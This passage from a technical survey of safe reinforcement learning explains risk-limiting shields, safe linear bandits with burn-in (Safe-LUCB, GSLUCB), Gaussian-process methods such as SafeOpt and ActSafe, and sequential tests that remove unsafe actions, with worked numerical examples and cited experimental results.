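If the robot never chooses at random, the optimistic shield keeps it within the risk limit on the roads, because there is only one route and the total includes every risk taken. With the coin toss, the shield fails to enforce the limit. Driving across the second road brings the total to 0.0855 if the robot drove across the first road, and to 0.09 if it took the bridge. Both totals are within the allowance of 0.1, so the shield permits the second crossing in both cases, and the overall risk comes to 23%. In the two rooms, the shield fails even without a coin toss. The harmful action in the left room uses 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, exactly the allowance, so the shield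 permits it. The same calculation applies in the right room, so the shield permits the harmful action there too and leaves policy 4 unchanged.

| Shield | Harmful action, left room | Harmful action, right room | Highest possible probability of damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | blocked | blocked | 0% |
| Pessimistic | blocked | blocked | 0% |
| Optimistic | allowed | allowed | 100% |
| Saturated (one example) | allowed | blocked | 50% |

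In general, the optimistic shield does not alter any safe policy, but it guarantees only that the choices on any single path fit *some* safe policy. The pessimistic shield guarantees that the probability of harm stays within the limit. It interferes only if the choices so far fit some unsafe policy, which in practice they nearly always do.

A saturated shield keeps the probability of harm within the limit and cannot allow any more policies without exceeding it. The two-room example has many such shields. One allows the harmful action only on the left and another only on the right. Others split the allowance, for example by permitting the action with a probability of up to 30% on the left and 70% on the right. None of them is best for every learner, so someone has to decide where the risk is worth taking. Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists, but their general proof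 does not show how to compute one.

### Growing a shield from experience

The practical method approaches a saturated shield step by step, using the choices a learner proposes. The offline version starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions and works through a log of earlier runs. For each entry, a program adds the recorded choice to the shield, along with the choices that led to it. It then calculates the highest probability of harm under any policy the enlarged shield allows. If this exceeds the limit, the program removes what it just added.

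In the two-room example, suppose the log records the harmful action on the left first. Allowing it raises the worst-case risk to 50%, so the program keeps it. Allowing the harmful action on the right as well would raise the risk to 100%, so the program rejects that one. If the entries were in the opposite order, the program would keep the action on the right and reject the one on the left. An unimportant action early in the log can therefore cause the program to reject a more valuable one later.

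The online version needs no log. It keeps the shield fixed during each episode and adds the learner's proposals afterwards, so it blocks each new risky choice the first time and may allow it from the next episode on. Updating after every step would be quicker but unsafe. Whether chance sent the robot to the left room or the right, the robot would propose the harmful action there, and the shield would add it and let it through. The robot would therefore be certain to cause damage in its first episode, even though each shield met the limit when considered alone.

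The limit applies to each episode separately. With a limit of 5%, a learner could still cause harm in 50 out of 1,000 training episodes on average.

Heck and colleagues tested the shields on four simulated tasks: a slippery corridor with a pit, a battery-powered device that has to manage its energy, and a small and a large drone-delivery grid. In the results below, the agent pursued reward without regard to safety, and the limit was 20%. Each cell gives the probability of harm, followed by the share of the agent's proposed actions that the shield allowed.

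| Task | No shield | Classical | Additive delta | Online | Offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 12.5% | 0%; 2% | 12.5%; 74% | 12.5%; 94% | 12.5%; 97% |
| Power management | 47.9% | 0%; 77% | 47.9%; 100% | 6.2%; 87% | 9.7%; 91% |
| Small drone grid | 24.0% | 0%; 21% | 24.0%; 100% | 16.0%; 54% | 20.0%; 66% |
| Large drone grid | 91.2% | 0%; 16% | 13.9%; 92% | 19.7%; 73% | 20.0%; 74% |

The agent in the corridor stayed within the limit on the probability of harm without any shield, yet the classical shield blocked 98% of its actions. The additive delta-shield exceeded the limit in two tasks, where it blocked nothing. On the large drone grid it allowed less harm and more freedom than the constructed shields, but its design did not guarantee this. The original delta-shield behaved exactly like the classical one because every task had a policy with no risk. The pessimistic shield was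 about as strict as those two. The optimistic shield blocked very little, and with a randomly acting agent in the corridor it let the probability of harm reach 73% under a limit of 5%.

The constructed shields work well only if the agent repeats its behavior. On the small drone grid, they allowed 72% of a random agent's actions, the same share as the classical shield. This is probably because a random agent rarely produces the same history twice, so permission for one history seldom applies again. A memoryless variant, which grants permission by state regardless of history, raised the share to 81% on that grid. But on the large drone grid, it allowed the reward-seeking agent no more than the classical shield did.

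The offline shields in the table used a million recorded steps, although most came close to their final permissiveness after about 40,000. The online shield was the slowest, but it handled at least 700 decisions per second in these tests. All of this assumes that the transition probabilities are known exactly.

### Letting the learner divide the risk

The impossibility proof depends on the shield having no information about what the learner will do in the other room. The method of Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall avoids this problem by making the learner commit in advance. Each state has a safety level q, the highest probability of harm still permitted from that state on. When the learner chooses an action, it also chooses a safety level for every possible next state. The average of these levels, weighted by the probability of each state, may not exceed q, and no level may be lower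 than the minimal risk of its state.

In the two-room example, the learner starts with q = 0.5. It can assign level 1 to the left room and 0 to the right, which averages 0.5. It is then allowed to take the harmful action in the left room but not in the right. The reverse assignment is also valid, so the learner can try both and see which earns more reward. The researchers prove that any policy learned this way meets the limit, and that the best safe policy remains available when the values of V are exact.

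In six simulated tasks, the largest with more than 100,000 states, the learner stayed within the limit throughout training. It learned noticeably more slowly than an unshielded learner in two tasks where the shortest route was too dangerous. The method also complicates each decision, because the learner must choose a number for every possible next state.

Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, divide the overall risk limit more simply. They give each time step its own threshold, and the thresholds add up to at most the limit. An action is allowed if its risk, assuming a cautious backup policy takes over afterwards, is below the current threshold. Otherwise, the backup policy acts immediately. Together, the allowed actions can then add no more than the limit to the backup policy's own risk.

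An equal split is usually too strict. With a 5% limit and 50 steps, each step gets 0.1%, which rules out even one trip to D on the icy floor. Goodall and Belardinelli therefore also describe a running balance that subtracts only the immediate chance of harm at each step. This permits more, but the safety proof requires the thresholds to add up to the limit, and with a running balance they might not. For example, a trip to D and back without a slide involves no immediate chance of falling, so the robot could repeat it any number of times without reducing the balance.

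In tests on four tasks with known models, the new shield earned more reward than the 2025 method on every task. On a bridge-crossing task, its average return was 1.00, compared with 0.93 for the 2025 method. Each method fell slightly short of the required safety probability on one task (95.1% instead of 96% for the new shield, 98.5% instead of 99% for the 2025 method), but both shortfalls were within measurement error.

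### ProSh: a budget based on a learned estimate

The shields described so far get their risk figures from a known model. ProSh, introduced in *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025), replaces those figures with estimates from a cost critic, a neural network that learns from experience to predict the lowest expected future cost after each action. ProSh keeps the average cost within a budget, with later costs counting for less.

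ProSh adjusts the probabilities with which the learner chooses its actions. Suppose one action has a reward and a cost of 1, the other has a reward and a cost of 0, and the budget is 0.5. A classical shield would block the first action. If the learner proposes to take that action every time, ProSh substitutes the lowest-cost action half the time, just often enough to meet the budget. The expected cost is then 0.5, and the expected reward is also 0.5, the highest that the budget permits.

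In longer tasks, the learner also proposes a budget for the harm that may follow each action. The shield raises any budget that is below the critic's estimate of the minimum harm, then checks whether the average fits the current budget. If not, the shield mixes in the backup action, which has the lowest estimated harm. After each step, it adjusts the remaining budget based on how the new state's estimated minimum harm differs from what was expected.

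The guarantee depends on the critic. If its estimates are never wrong by more than Δ, and the starting budget covers the estimated minimum cost, then

expected discounted cost ≤ starting budget + 2Δ / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor, the weight of a cost one step later relative to the same cost now. With γ = 0.99, an error of only 0.05 adds 10 to the bound, which would double a budget of 10. The bound is therefore weakest early in training, when the critic has seen little data. Starting with a smaller budget can compensate, but only if the designers know roughly how large the error is.

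Even with a perfect critic, the bound limits expected discounted cost, not the probability of harm. With γ = 0.99, damage at step 100 counts 37% as much as the same damage at the start.

ProSh can also allocate its budget poorly when outcomes are random. The two rooms both have an estimated minimum cost of zero, so each receives a budget of 0.5, and the learner may take the harmful action half the time in either. If that action gives a reward of 10 in the left room and 1 in the right, the learner averages 2.75, while the 2025 method with a known model could assign all the risk to the left room and average 5. The optimality proof for ProSh therefore covers only deterministic environments, and its developers suggest learning where risk is most worthwhile as a next step.

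Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared ProSh with five other algorithms on six simulated robot tasks, with three random seeds each. ProSh's cost stayed within the budget of 10 throughout training in two tasks with a speed limit, and after a short initial period in two tasks that involved circling inside a boundary. In the two tasks where a robot had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards, its average cost was mostly below the budget of 5, but the variation between runs extended above it. Only PPO-Saute was consistently safer. It earned almost no reward in the two goal tasks, but on one of the speed-limit tasks it was both safe and the highest-scoring algorithm.

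## Burn-in inside a set already known to be safe

A learner without a model of its environment can begin with a few actions that engineers already trust, use them to gather data, and approve more actions as the data come in. Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2019), in *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints*, worked out how long this burn-in phase should last in a linear bandit, where each action is a list of numbers and its average result is a weighted sum of them, with unknown weights. Their algorithm, Safe-LUCB, never needs to try an unsafe action, because it can learn the weights from safe actions and use them to determine which other actions are safe.

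### Two dials and a pipe

Suppose a pump has two dials. A setting is a point x = (x₁, x₂) in a disc of radius 1, with the neutral position at the centre. In each round, the learner picks a setting and receives a loss with mean μ₁x₁ + μ₂x₂, where the weights μ are unknown. A loss of −0.4 means 0.4 units of extra flow. The learner wants as much flow as possible, but the pipe can carry at most 0.5 extra units.

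Safe-LUCB handles any limit of the form

μᵀBx ≤ c

where the engineers know the matrix B and the number c. For the pump, c is 0.5 and B is −I, which only reverses the sign of the loss. The learner sees a noisy reading of the loss but no reading of μᵀBx, so it has to work out the constraint from its estimate of μ. The limit applies to the average result of a setting, so random variation in a single round does not count as a violation.

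Before any trials, the engineers know only that the length of μ is at most S. The starting set contains every action that is safe for all such μ, which means every x with ‖Bx‖ ≤ c/S. For the pump, S = 1, so the starting set is a disc of radius 0.5. Even if the dials were as powerful as the engineers think possible, no setting in this disc could produce more than 0.5 units.

During burn-in, the learner picks random settings from the starting set for T′ rounds. It then estimates μ by least squares and draws a confidence set around the estimate, a region that very probably contains the true μ. In every later round it approves the actions that are safe for all parameters in the confidence set:

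μ̂ᵀBx + β · ‖Bx‖ ≤ c

Here μ̂ is the estimate, and the second term is a margin for error. The length ‖Bx‖ is weighted by the data, so the margin is small in directions the learner has explored thoroughly.

The learner picks the approved action with the lowest loss under the most favourable parameters in the confidence set. It is therefore optimistic about loss and pessimistic about safety. It updates the estimate and the approved set after each round.

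Suppose the estimate is (0.4, 0), so that turning the first dial left increases the flow. If the confidence set is a disc of radius r, the flow at distance s to the left could be as high as (0.4 + r)s. The learner can therefore go as far as 0.5 / (0.4 + r), or to the edge of the disc if that is closer.

| Radius of the confidence set | Farthest approved setting to the left | Extra flow there if the estimate is correct |
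|---|---|---|
| Starting set only | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 1 (the optimum) | 0.40 |

The safety guarantee limits false admissions over the whole run. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true μ lies in every confidence set, so every approved action is safe. The guarantee does not limit false rejections, which appear as regret.

### The regret of safety

In an ordinary linear bandit, the optimal action is always available, so an optimistic learner's highest reward estimate is at least as high as the true optimal reward. Its regret comes only from overestimating rewards. If the approved set excludes the optimal action, even the highest estimate can fall below the true optimal reward. Amani and colleagues call this shortfall the regret of safety.

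For example, suppose the limit concerned the pump's temperature instead of its flow. Even if the flow at each setting were known exactly, uncertainty about temperature might restrict the learner to settings up to 0.83. The best expected flow would then be 0.33, while the optimum gives 0.40, so the regret of safety would be 0.07 per round until the approved set includes the optimum.

Whether it ever reaches the optimum depends on the safety gap Δ, the distance between the limit and the constrained quantity at the best safe action x*:

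Δ = c − μᵀBx*

If the true μ is (0.4, 0), the best setting produces 0.4 units and the gap is 0.1. The approved set will certainly include this setting once r is 0.05 or less. In the table, the set already included it at r = 0.1, but only because the estimate there was exactly right. An estimate can be off by r, so the proof has to allow for an error of 2r.

If the dials are twice as powerful, with μ = (0.8, 0), the pipe's limit stops the learner at distance 0.625, and the gap is zero. With a correct estimate and a radius of 0.1, the learner loses 0.056 units per round. At a radius of 0.05, it loses 0.029. More data reduce the loss but never eliminate it, because any uncertainty keeps the learner slightly below the limit.

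A positive gap is a strong condition. When the possible actions form a convex set like the disc, it requires the best safe action to be the best action overall, so the safety limit does not reduce the best achievable reward. The zero-gap case covers all problems in which the limit does reduce it. This case is the worst for the proof, but it may be the usual one in practice.

### How long burn-in has to last

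The radius of the confidence set shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√T′, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. With a known positive gap, the learner can stop burn-in once the radius is small enough for the approved set to include the optimum. The required number of rounds is about

T′ = 8L²‖B‖²β² / (λ₋Δ²)

where L is the length of the longest action and λ₋ measures how much the random actions vary in the direction where they vary least. A gap half as wide requires a burn-in four times as long. The planned number of rounds, T, matters only through β², which grows with the logarithm of T. After burn-in there is no regret of safety, and the total regret grows like √T, up to logarithmic factors, as in a linear bandit without a safety limit.

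When the gap is zero, no burn-in is long enough to remove the regret of safety. The proof then balances two sources of regret. Burn-in adds about T′, and the remaining rounds add about 1/√T′ each, or T/√T′ in total. The two are equal when T′ is about T^(2/3), so the total regret also grows like T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000. The average regret per round approaches zero at both rates, but much more slowly at T^(2/3).

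For the pump, we can calculate both lengths with random settings on the edge of the starting disc, and the noise level and error probability that Amani and colleagues used in their simulations (0.1 and 1%):

| Planned rounds | Burn-in with a known gap of 0.1 | Burn-in for the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 15,700 | 7,300 |
| 1,000,000 | 16,500 | 34,600 |
| 10,000,000 | 17,300 | 162,900 |

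Planning for ten times as many rounds lengthens the burn-in by only about 5% when the gap is known, but makes the worst-case burn-in almost five times as long. In the shortest run, however, the known-gap burn-in is longer than the worst-case one. Its length grows logarithmically in T, but the constant factor can still be large. Each burn-in round also loses 0.4 units of flow on average, since random settings increase the flow as often as they reduce it.

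A small change makes the required burn-in independent of T, the planned number of rounds, though it still depends on the gap. The learner can keep only parameters that have been in every confidence set so far. The approved set then never shrinks, so the optimum stays in it once it enters.

### When the gap is unknown

The shorter burn-in requires the learner to know the gap or a lower bound on it. Engineers who don't know how powerful the dials are will rarely know either. GSLUCB, a second algorithm in the 2019 paper, estimates the gap during burn-in.

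The algorithm starts with the worst-case burn-in length. After each round, it considers every parameter still in the confidence set, finds the best safe action under that parameter, and computes the gap. The smallest of these gaps is a lower bound on the true gap. The algorithm uses this bound to update the burn-in length, and stops burn-in once it has completed that many rounds.

For the pump, a confidence set of radius 0.1 around (0.4, 0) still includes a weight of 0.5, for which the gap is zero, so the learner must plan for the worst case. At a radius of 0.05, the largest plausible weight is 0.45 and the gap must be at least 0.05. A gap of 0.05 requires a burn-in four times as long as a gap of 0.1, so the learner continues. As the radius shrinks further, the lower bound on the gap approaches 0.1 and the planned burn-in gets shorter.

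Amani and colleagues tested GSLUCB on problems with 15 actions, each a list of four numbers, with five of the actions drawn from the starting set. Averaged over 20 random problems, all with a positive gap, GSLUCB had much lower regret than Safe-LUCB run as if the gap were zero, and its regret was close to that of Safe-LUCB given the true gap. They give no regret proof for GSLUCB beyond the worst-case rate. Finding the smallest gap can be difficult when there are infinitely many actions, and they solved that problem only for a finite list.

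### What happens without burn-in

Skipping burn-in can keep the best action out of the approved set for a long time, even though an optimistic learner explores during normal use. Amani and colleagues tested this over 100,000 rounds on a problem with two dials that each range from −1 to 1, where the best action was to turn both dials to −1. With a burn-in of 1,054 rounds, the approved set included this action from the end of burn-in onwards. Without burn-in, the set still did not include it after 50,000 rounds, and regret was much higher.

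At the best action, the constrained quantity was about −2.3, well below the limit of 0.9 by a gap of about 3.2. The learner still rejected this action because it lacked the data to prove that the action was safe.

One possible reason is that random play during burn-in collects both the data that help reduce loss and the data that help enlarge the approved set, which can differ. The first dial had a weight of 0.9 and the second only 0.044, so a learner seeking low loss gained almost nothing from studying the second weight. But the two weights counted almost equally in the safety constraint at the optimum.

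Burn-in can also be spread over many rounds instead of played as a single block. *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh, 2020) adapts one of its algorithms to the same problem in this way. Before each round, the algorithm checks whether it has enough data in every direction for the approved set to include the optimum. If not, it plays a random action from the starting set. The number of these random rounds grows only logarithmically with T, and total regret again grows like √T. The check requires a known positive gap, as in Safe-LUCB, and the paper does not cover the zero-gap case.

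### Can the two-thirds rate be improved?

The 2019 paper left open whether an algorithm could beat T^(2/3) when the gap is zero. There is some reason to think so, because the proof doesn't account for what the learner learns about safety after burn-in, and treats the uncertainty at the end of burn-in as if it lasted for the rest of the run.

For the pump, T^(2/3) is certainly too pessimistic. The learner wants flow, and the limit also applies to flow, so every reading of the loss also measures the constrained quantity. If uncertainty about μ keeps the optimum out of the approved set, the learner can find an approved setting in the same direction that might produce 0.5 units, which is at least as much as the optimum produces. There is therefore no regret of safety, with or without burn-in. In *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints*, Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett (2024) identify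 this as a special case in which their √T rate carries over to the setting of Safe-LUCB.

Their main result is for a different setting, in which the learner receives a noisy reading of the constrained quantity after every round. The learner also knows one safe action, with its cost c₀ and reward r₀. Each reward lies between 0 and 1, and the average cost must stay below τ. Their algorithm, LC-LUCB, has no separate burn-in and achieves regret of about

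d√T · (1 − r₀) / (τ − c₀)

where d is the number of unknown weights, and the formula leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

LC-LUCB avoids burn-in by enlarging the bonus it gives to actions with uncertain rewards. When the optimum is not yet in the approved set, the learner can still choose a point on the line between the safe action and the optimum, as far along as the cost estimate permits. If the cost estimate in that direction is very uncertain, the learner has little data there, so the reward estimate is uncertain too. A large enough bonus can then offset the reward lost by stopping short. The learner tries the point, observes its cost, and can go further next time.

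The size of the bonus depends on the known safe action. With a limit of 0.5 and a safe action with cost 0.1 and reward 0.2, the learner must widen its reward margin by a factor of 5. If the safe action's cost is 0.4, the factor is 17. A safe action very close to the limit leaves little room to try other actions, so the learner needs a stronger incentive to explore. If the safe action's cost and reward are unknown, the learner has to repeat that action briefly at the start to estimate them.

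This argument fails in the original setting because trying an action may not provide information about its safety. Uncertainty about the reward of x depends on how well the learner has explored the direction x, while uncertainty about its safety depends on how well the learner has explored the direction Bx. For a general matrix B, these two directions can be quite different, as in the simulation with two dials.

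Hutchinson, Turan and Alizadeh (2023), in *Directional Optimism for Safe Linear Bandits*, also assume readings of the constraint. They use two sets of actions, an optimistic set of all actions that might be safe and a smaller set of actions that are certainly safe. Their algorithm, ROFUL, picks the most promising action from the optimistic set, then keeps its direction but moves back towards the origin until the action is certainly safe. ROFUL matches the d√T rate without the fixed bonus, and did better in problems with less restrictive limits.

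Rates also improved in online convex optimisation, a related problem in which the loss function can change every round. *Safe Online Convex Optimization with Unknown Linear Safety Constraints* (Chaudhary and Kalathil, 2021) proved a rate of T^(2/3) for a learner that starts from a known safe action and receives noisy readings of the constraints. *Optimistic Safety for Online Convex Optimization with Unknown Linear Constraints* (Hutchinson, Chen and Alizadeh, 2024) reduced this to √T under the same assumptions, still without violations. The slower rate was therefore due to the earlier method rather than the safety requirement.

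No algorithm can avoid regret of order √T in ordinary linear bandits. For a bandit with K separate actions whose average cost must stay below the limit in every round, *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints* (Pacchiano, Bartlett and colleagues, 2020) proves a lower bound on the order of √(KT) or 1/(τ − c₀)², whichever is larger. The second term is 100 if the known safe action is 0.1 below the limit, and 10,000 if it is 0.01 below. Some regret from starting near the limit is therefore unavoidable in that setting. None of these papers determines whether T^(2/3) is the best possible rate in the original problem, with a zero gap, a general matrix B and no readings of the constraint.

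### A starting set without a burn-in

The most recent of these methods drops burn-in by assuming more about the actions. In *Safety by Design*, each action is a single dose between 0 and 1, and a known curve g describes how the effect increases with the dose. The patient's medical data determine the average benefit and toxicity of a full dose, through unknown weights. Choosing a dose multiplies both the average toxicity and its random variation by the value of g at that dose.

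A dose of zero is always safe, and known bounds on the weights and the noise provide a larger starting range. Suppose toxicity is allowed to exceed 1 in at most 5% of cases, a full dose has an average toxicity of at most 2, and random variation requires adding a margin of 0.49 to that average. Then any dose with up to 1 / 2.49, or 40%, of the effect of a full dose is safe for the first patient. If later data show that a similar patient has an average toxicity of 0.8 at full dose, the limit rises to 1 / 1.29, or 78%.

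Regret grows like d√T without any random phase. In this model, a small dose is as informative as a large one, because dividing the measured toxicity by g gives the toxicity of a full dose with the same noise at every dose. The learner can therefore use the highest approved dose from the start and still learn everything it needs. In a real trial, measurement error probably would not shrink in proportion to the dose, so very small doses would reveal less than the model assumes.

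### SafeOpt and its descendants

In a linear model, testing a few safe actions near the centre can be enough to learn the weights, and therefore the safety of every other action. Most real systems are not linear, however. If vibration rises and falls irregularly along a valve's range, for example, measurements at one end are of little use for predicting vibration at the other.

The standard tool for such problems is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate and a margin of error for every setting. The margin is narrow near settings the learner has measured and widens with distance from them. A function called the kernel determines how similar the results of neighbouring settings should be.

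SafeOpt, which Sui, Gotovos, Burdick and Krause introduced in 2015, uses a Gaussian process to grow an approved set from a safe starting set, or seed. Like the valve controller with the vibration sensor, it approves new actions by combining measurements at approved ones with a bound on how much neighbouring actions can differ. It then considers the approved actions that might be the best or might allow it to approve more, and measures the one with the widest margin of error.

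The second group, like burn-in, produces measurements meant to enlarge the approved set. SafeOpt chooses these measurements near the boundary of the approved set, whereas Safe-LUCB picks its burn-in measurements at random. The proof shows that, with high probability, SafeOpt takes only safe actions and comes close to the best action it can reach from the seed. The proof does not bound regret, as Amani and colleagues point out. Hutchinson, Turan and Alizadeh add that safe methods based on Gaussian processes typically assume that the best action is not exactly at the limit.

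Later researchers extended this approach to MDPs. *ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) describes two groups of methods. One group works with a finite number of states and actions and assumes that a smooth function describes how safe each state is. The other treats a whole controller as a single action and adjusts its parameters between episodes. The paper reports that methods in the second group have learned safely and from little data on real systems, but work only for simple controllers with a few parameters.

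### Safe actions that the learner never finds

The phrase "reach from the seed" contains an important restriction that is easy to miss. Suppose a valve has nine settings, and setting n produces n units of output. Vibration must stay below 10, and engineers know that it changes by at most 3 between neighbouring settings. They vouch for the safety of settings 1 and 2.

| Setting | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
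|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True vibration | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 11 | 12 | 9 | 6 | 5 |

The learner can approve settings 3 and 4, but the approved set stops growing there even with a noise-free sensor, because setting 4 vibrates at 8 and so setting 5 could reach 11.

Setting 5 is unsafe, so the learner is right to leave it out. Settings 7, 8 and 9 are safe, but the learner can never confirm this. To approve setting 7, it would need a measurement close to it, and the settings in between are all either unsafe or out of reach. More measurements at settings 1 to 4 would not help, and a tighter bound on the change between neighbours would be wrong because some neighbouring settings differ by 3.

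The learner loses five units of output each round by using setting 4 instead of 9, or 5,000 units over 1,000 rounds, so its regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T. SafeOpt's guarantee still holds because it compares the learner only with the best setting the learner can reach, which is setting 4.

The learner needs outside information to solve this problem. If the engineers also vouch for setting 8, the learner can approve settings 7 and 9 as soon as it has measured setting 8. A seed with actions from several separate regions can therefore be more useful than a larger seed from one region.

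This cannot happen to Safe-LUCB, because its safe actions form a single convex region around the origin. But when actions are separate and have no known similarity, trying one does not show whether another is safe. Pacchiano and colleagues note in their 2024 paper that a learner that must be safe in every round can then never leave its starting set.

### ActSafe: from safe actions to safe policies

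ActSafe (As et al.) grows a set of approved policies instead of approved actions. It is for tasks such as robot control, where states and actions are continuous and the learner does not know how actions change the state. A policy counts as safe if its average cost per episode is at most d, so it can still cause damage in some episodes.

The learner starts with at least one policy known to be safe, perhaps from a simulator or recorded demonstrations. It uses the data from each episode to build a model of the environment with a margin of error for every prediction. It then works in two stages:

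1. In the expansion stage, it ignores the task's reward. It chooses the approved policy that it expects to lead through the states and actions where the model is least certain. After each episode, it updates the model and the approved set.
2. After a fixed number of episodes, it switches to the approved policy that it expects to earn the most reward.

To check a new policy, the learner takes a policy already in the set and calculates its highest expected cost under any model that still fits the data. It adds an allowance for the difference between the two policies and approves the new one if the total is within the budget. The allowance covers the direct cost of choosing different actions and the chance that these actions lead to different states.

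This allowance can be large. Suppose an episode has 10 steps with a cost of at most 1 each, and the new policy's actions differ by 0.01 at every step. If cost and movement each change by at most one unit per unit of action, and the random noise in the movement has a standard deviation of 0.5, the allowance is 2.1. With 100 steps it is 201, although the episode's total cost cannot exceed 100. The allowance grows with the square of the episode's length, so in long tasks the learner can approve only policies almost identical to those already approved. The rule also works outwards from approved policies, so a safe policy can be cut off in the same way as setting 9.

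Yarden As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, ActSafe stays within the budget throughout learning and finds a nearly optimal policy after a finite number of episodes. They describe it as the first method with both guarantees for a learner that builds a model of a continuous environment. The proof requires smooth dynamics and costs, Gaussian noise, and a kernel that suits the true system. If the kernel assumes a smoother system than the real one, the margins of error will be too narrow and the learner may approve an unsafe policy.

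The experiments included an idealised version with a Gaussian process and a practical one for harder tasks, such as steering a simulated robot from camera images. The practical version models the environment with neural networks, which the proof for Gaussian processes does not automatically cover. On standard benchmarks, the practical version did well in tasks that are difficult to explore and caused significantly fewer violations than other methods, but this is a weaker result than the guarantee for the idealised version.

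Methods that optimize only for reward within the approved set did worse in these experiments because, like Safe-LUCB without burn-in, they don't collect the data needed to approve better policies and can settle on a poor one.

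## Sequential tests that remove unsafe actions

A learner that grows its approved set from a few trusted actions can miss safe actions on the far side of unsafe ones, as with valve setting 9. Castellano and colleagues instead start with every action and remove the unsafe ones. Their method uses only a damage signal, which equals 1 if a round caused damage and 0 otherwise. It needs no model, no safe starting set and no similarity between actions. The drawback is that the learner has to use some unsafe actions before it can remove them, though the proofs show that this exposure is limited.

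### Removing an action at its first harm

The simplest sequential test is the zero-tolerance rule from the valve example, which removes an action the first time it causes damage and never removes a safe one.

Let μ_a be the probability that action a causes damage in a round. The learner uses an unsafe action 1/μ_a times on average before the first damage, counting the damaging round itself. Expected exposure is therefore at most

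Σ 1/μ_a, summed over the unsafe actions

For the ten valve settings, the sum is 127 rounds, as in the earlier example. The bound holds however the learner chooses among the remaining actions. A learner that never picks setting 7 won't learn that it is unsafe, but it won't be exposed to that setting either.

An action that causes damage once in a million rounds adds a million to the bound, and the engineers can't calculate the bound in advance because they don't know μ_a.

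Finding all the unsafe actions takes longer, because the learner also spends rounds on safe ones. It must keep trying everything that remains. If it picks at random, with equal probability, from K actions of which M are unsafe, and each unsafe action causes damage with probability at least μ_low, the expected number of rounds is at most

(1/μ_low) · [K/M + (K − 1)/(M − 1) + … + (K − M + 1)/1]

For the valve, this bound is 1,650 rounds. The true average is about 750, because three of the four unsafe settings cause damage much more often than the 1% rate used for all four in the bound.

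### A test for a harm limit above zero

If engineers accept damage in up to 10% of rounds, the zero-tolerance rule is too strict, because it would eventually remove an action with a harm rate of 3%. The learner needs a test of whether an action's harm rate exceeds 10%.

Castellano and colleagues adapt the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. A sequential test checks the data after every trial and stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. For a harm limit μ and a slack ε, this one compares two hypotheses about an action:

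- H₀: μ_a ≤ μ − ε (the action is safe with room to spare)
- H₁: μ_a > μ (the action is unsafe)

The learner keeps a running score for each action, the log-likelihood ratio. It measures how much better a harm rate of μ explains the data than a harm rate of μ − ε. After n trials with k damaging ones, the score is

Λ = k · log(μ / (μ − ε)) + (n − k) · log((1 − μ) / (1 − μ + ε))

The learner removes the action once Λ reaches log(1/α), where α is the chosen error probability. The test is one-sided, so the learner can use it to remove an action but not to certify one as safe.

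With a harm limit of 0.1, a slack of 0.05 and α = 0.05, each damaging trial adds 0.693 to the score and each harmless trial subtracts 0.054. The threshold is log 20, or 2.996. Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada (2020), in *Learning to be safe, in finite time*, show that the test amounts to counting failures:

| Damaging trials so far | The learner removes the action if they occur within the first |
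|---|---|
| 5 | 13 trials |
| 6 | 27 trials |
| 7 | 41 trials |
| 10 | 82 trials |
| 15 | 151 trials |

Four damaging trials, even in a row, are not enough to remove an action. As the slack approaches the harm limit, however, H₀ comes to include only actions that never cause damage. A single damaging trial then rules out H₀, and the test becomes the zero-tolerance rule.

### Why the test removes every unsafe action

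If an action causes damage in exactly 10% of trials, its score rises by 0.1 × 0.693 − 0.9 × 0.054 = 0.0207 per trial on average. The score rises faster if the action causes damage more often. By the law of large numbers, if the learner keeps using an unsafe action, the action's score grows without limit with probability one, so it eventually crosses the threshold and the learner removes the action.

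The average rise at the harm limit is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, kl(μ, μ − ε), a measure of how easily data can distinguish the two harm rates. Castellano and colleagues bound the expected number of trials before removal by

1 + log(1/α) / kl(μ, μ − ε)

which is about 146 here. This figure is slightly too optimistic. The proof treats the last trial before removal as an average one that adds 0.0207, but the score can only cross the threshold on a damaging trial, which adds 0.693. Wald's equation, as *Beyond boundaries* (2024) presents it, includes the overshoot, the amount by which the score exceeds the threshold when the test stops. For an action just over the limit, the mean then lies between 145 and 179 trials.

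No other test with the same two guarantees could do much better. *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* (Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas, 2025) proves that any such test needs at least log(1/α)/kl trials on average, which is 145 in this case.

More harmful actions go sooner:

| True harm rate | Average trials before removal | Average damaging trials |
|---|---|---|
| just over 10% | 145–179 | 15–18 |
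| 15% | 52–64 | 8–10 |
| 20% | 31–39 | 6–8 |
| 50% | 9–12 | 5–6 |

### Why most safe actions stay

The second guarantee is that an action with a harm rate of at most μ − ε stays in the approved set forever with probability at least 1 − α. Castellano and colleagues prove this by considering every sequence of results that ends in removal. Each such sequence is at least 20 times as likely under a harm rate of 10% as under a rate of 5%. Together, these sequences have a probability of at most 1 under the 10% rate, so their probability under the 5% rate is at most 1/20.

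In *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot*, Fischer and Ramdas (2024) give a shorter proof, which works like a bet. A gambler starts with 1 unit. Each damaging trial doubles the money, and each harmless one multiplies it by 0.947. If the true harm rate is 5%, the bet is fair, because the average factor is 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 0.947 ≈ 1. By Ville's inequality, a gambler who makes fair bets and cannot go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning 1 unit into 20. If the harm rate is lower, the gambler loses money on average and is even less likely to reach 20 units.

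The guarantee covers the whole run, however long it is, although the learner checks the score after every trial.

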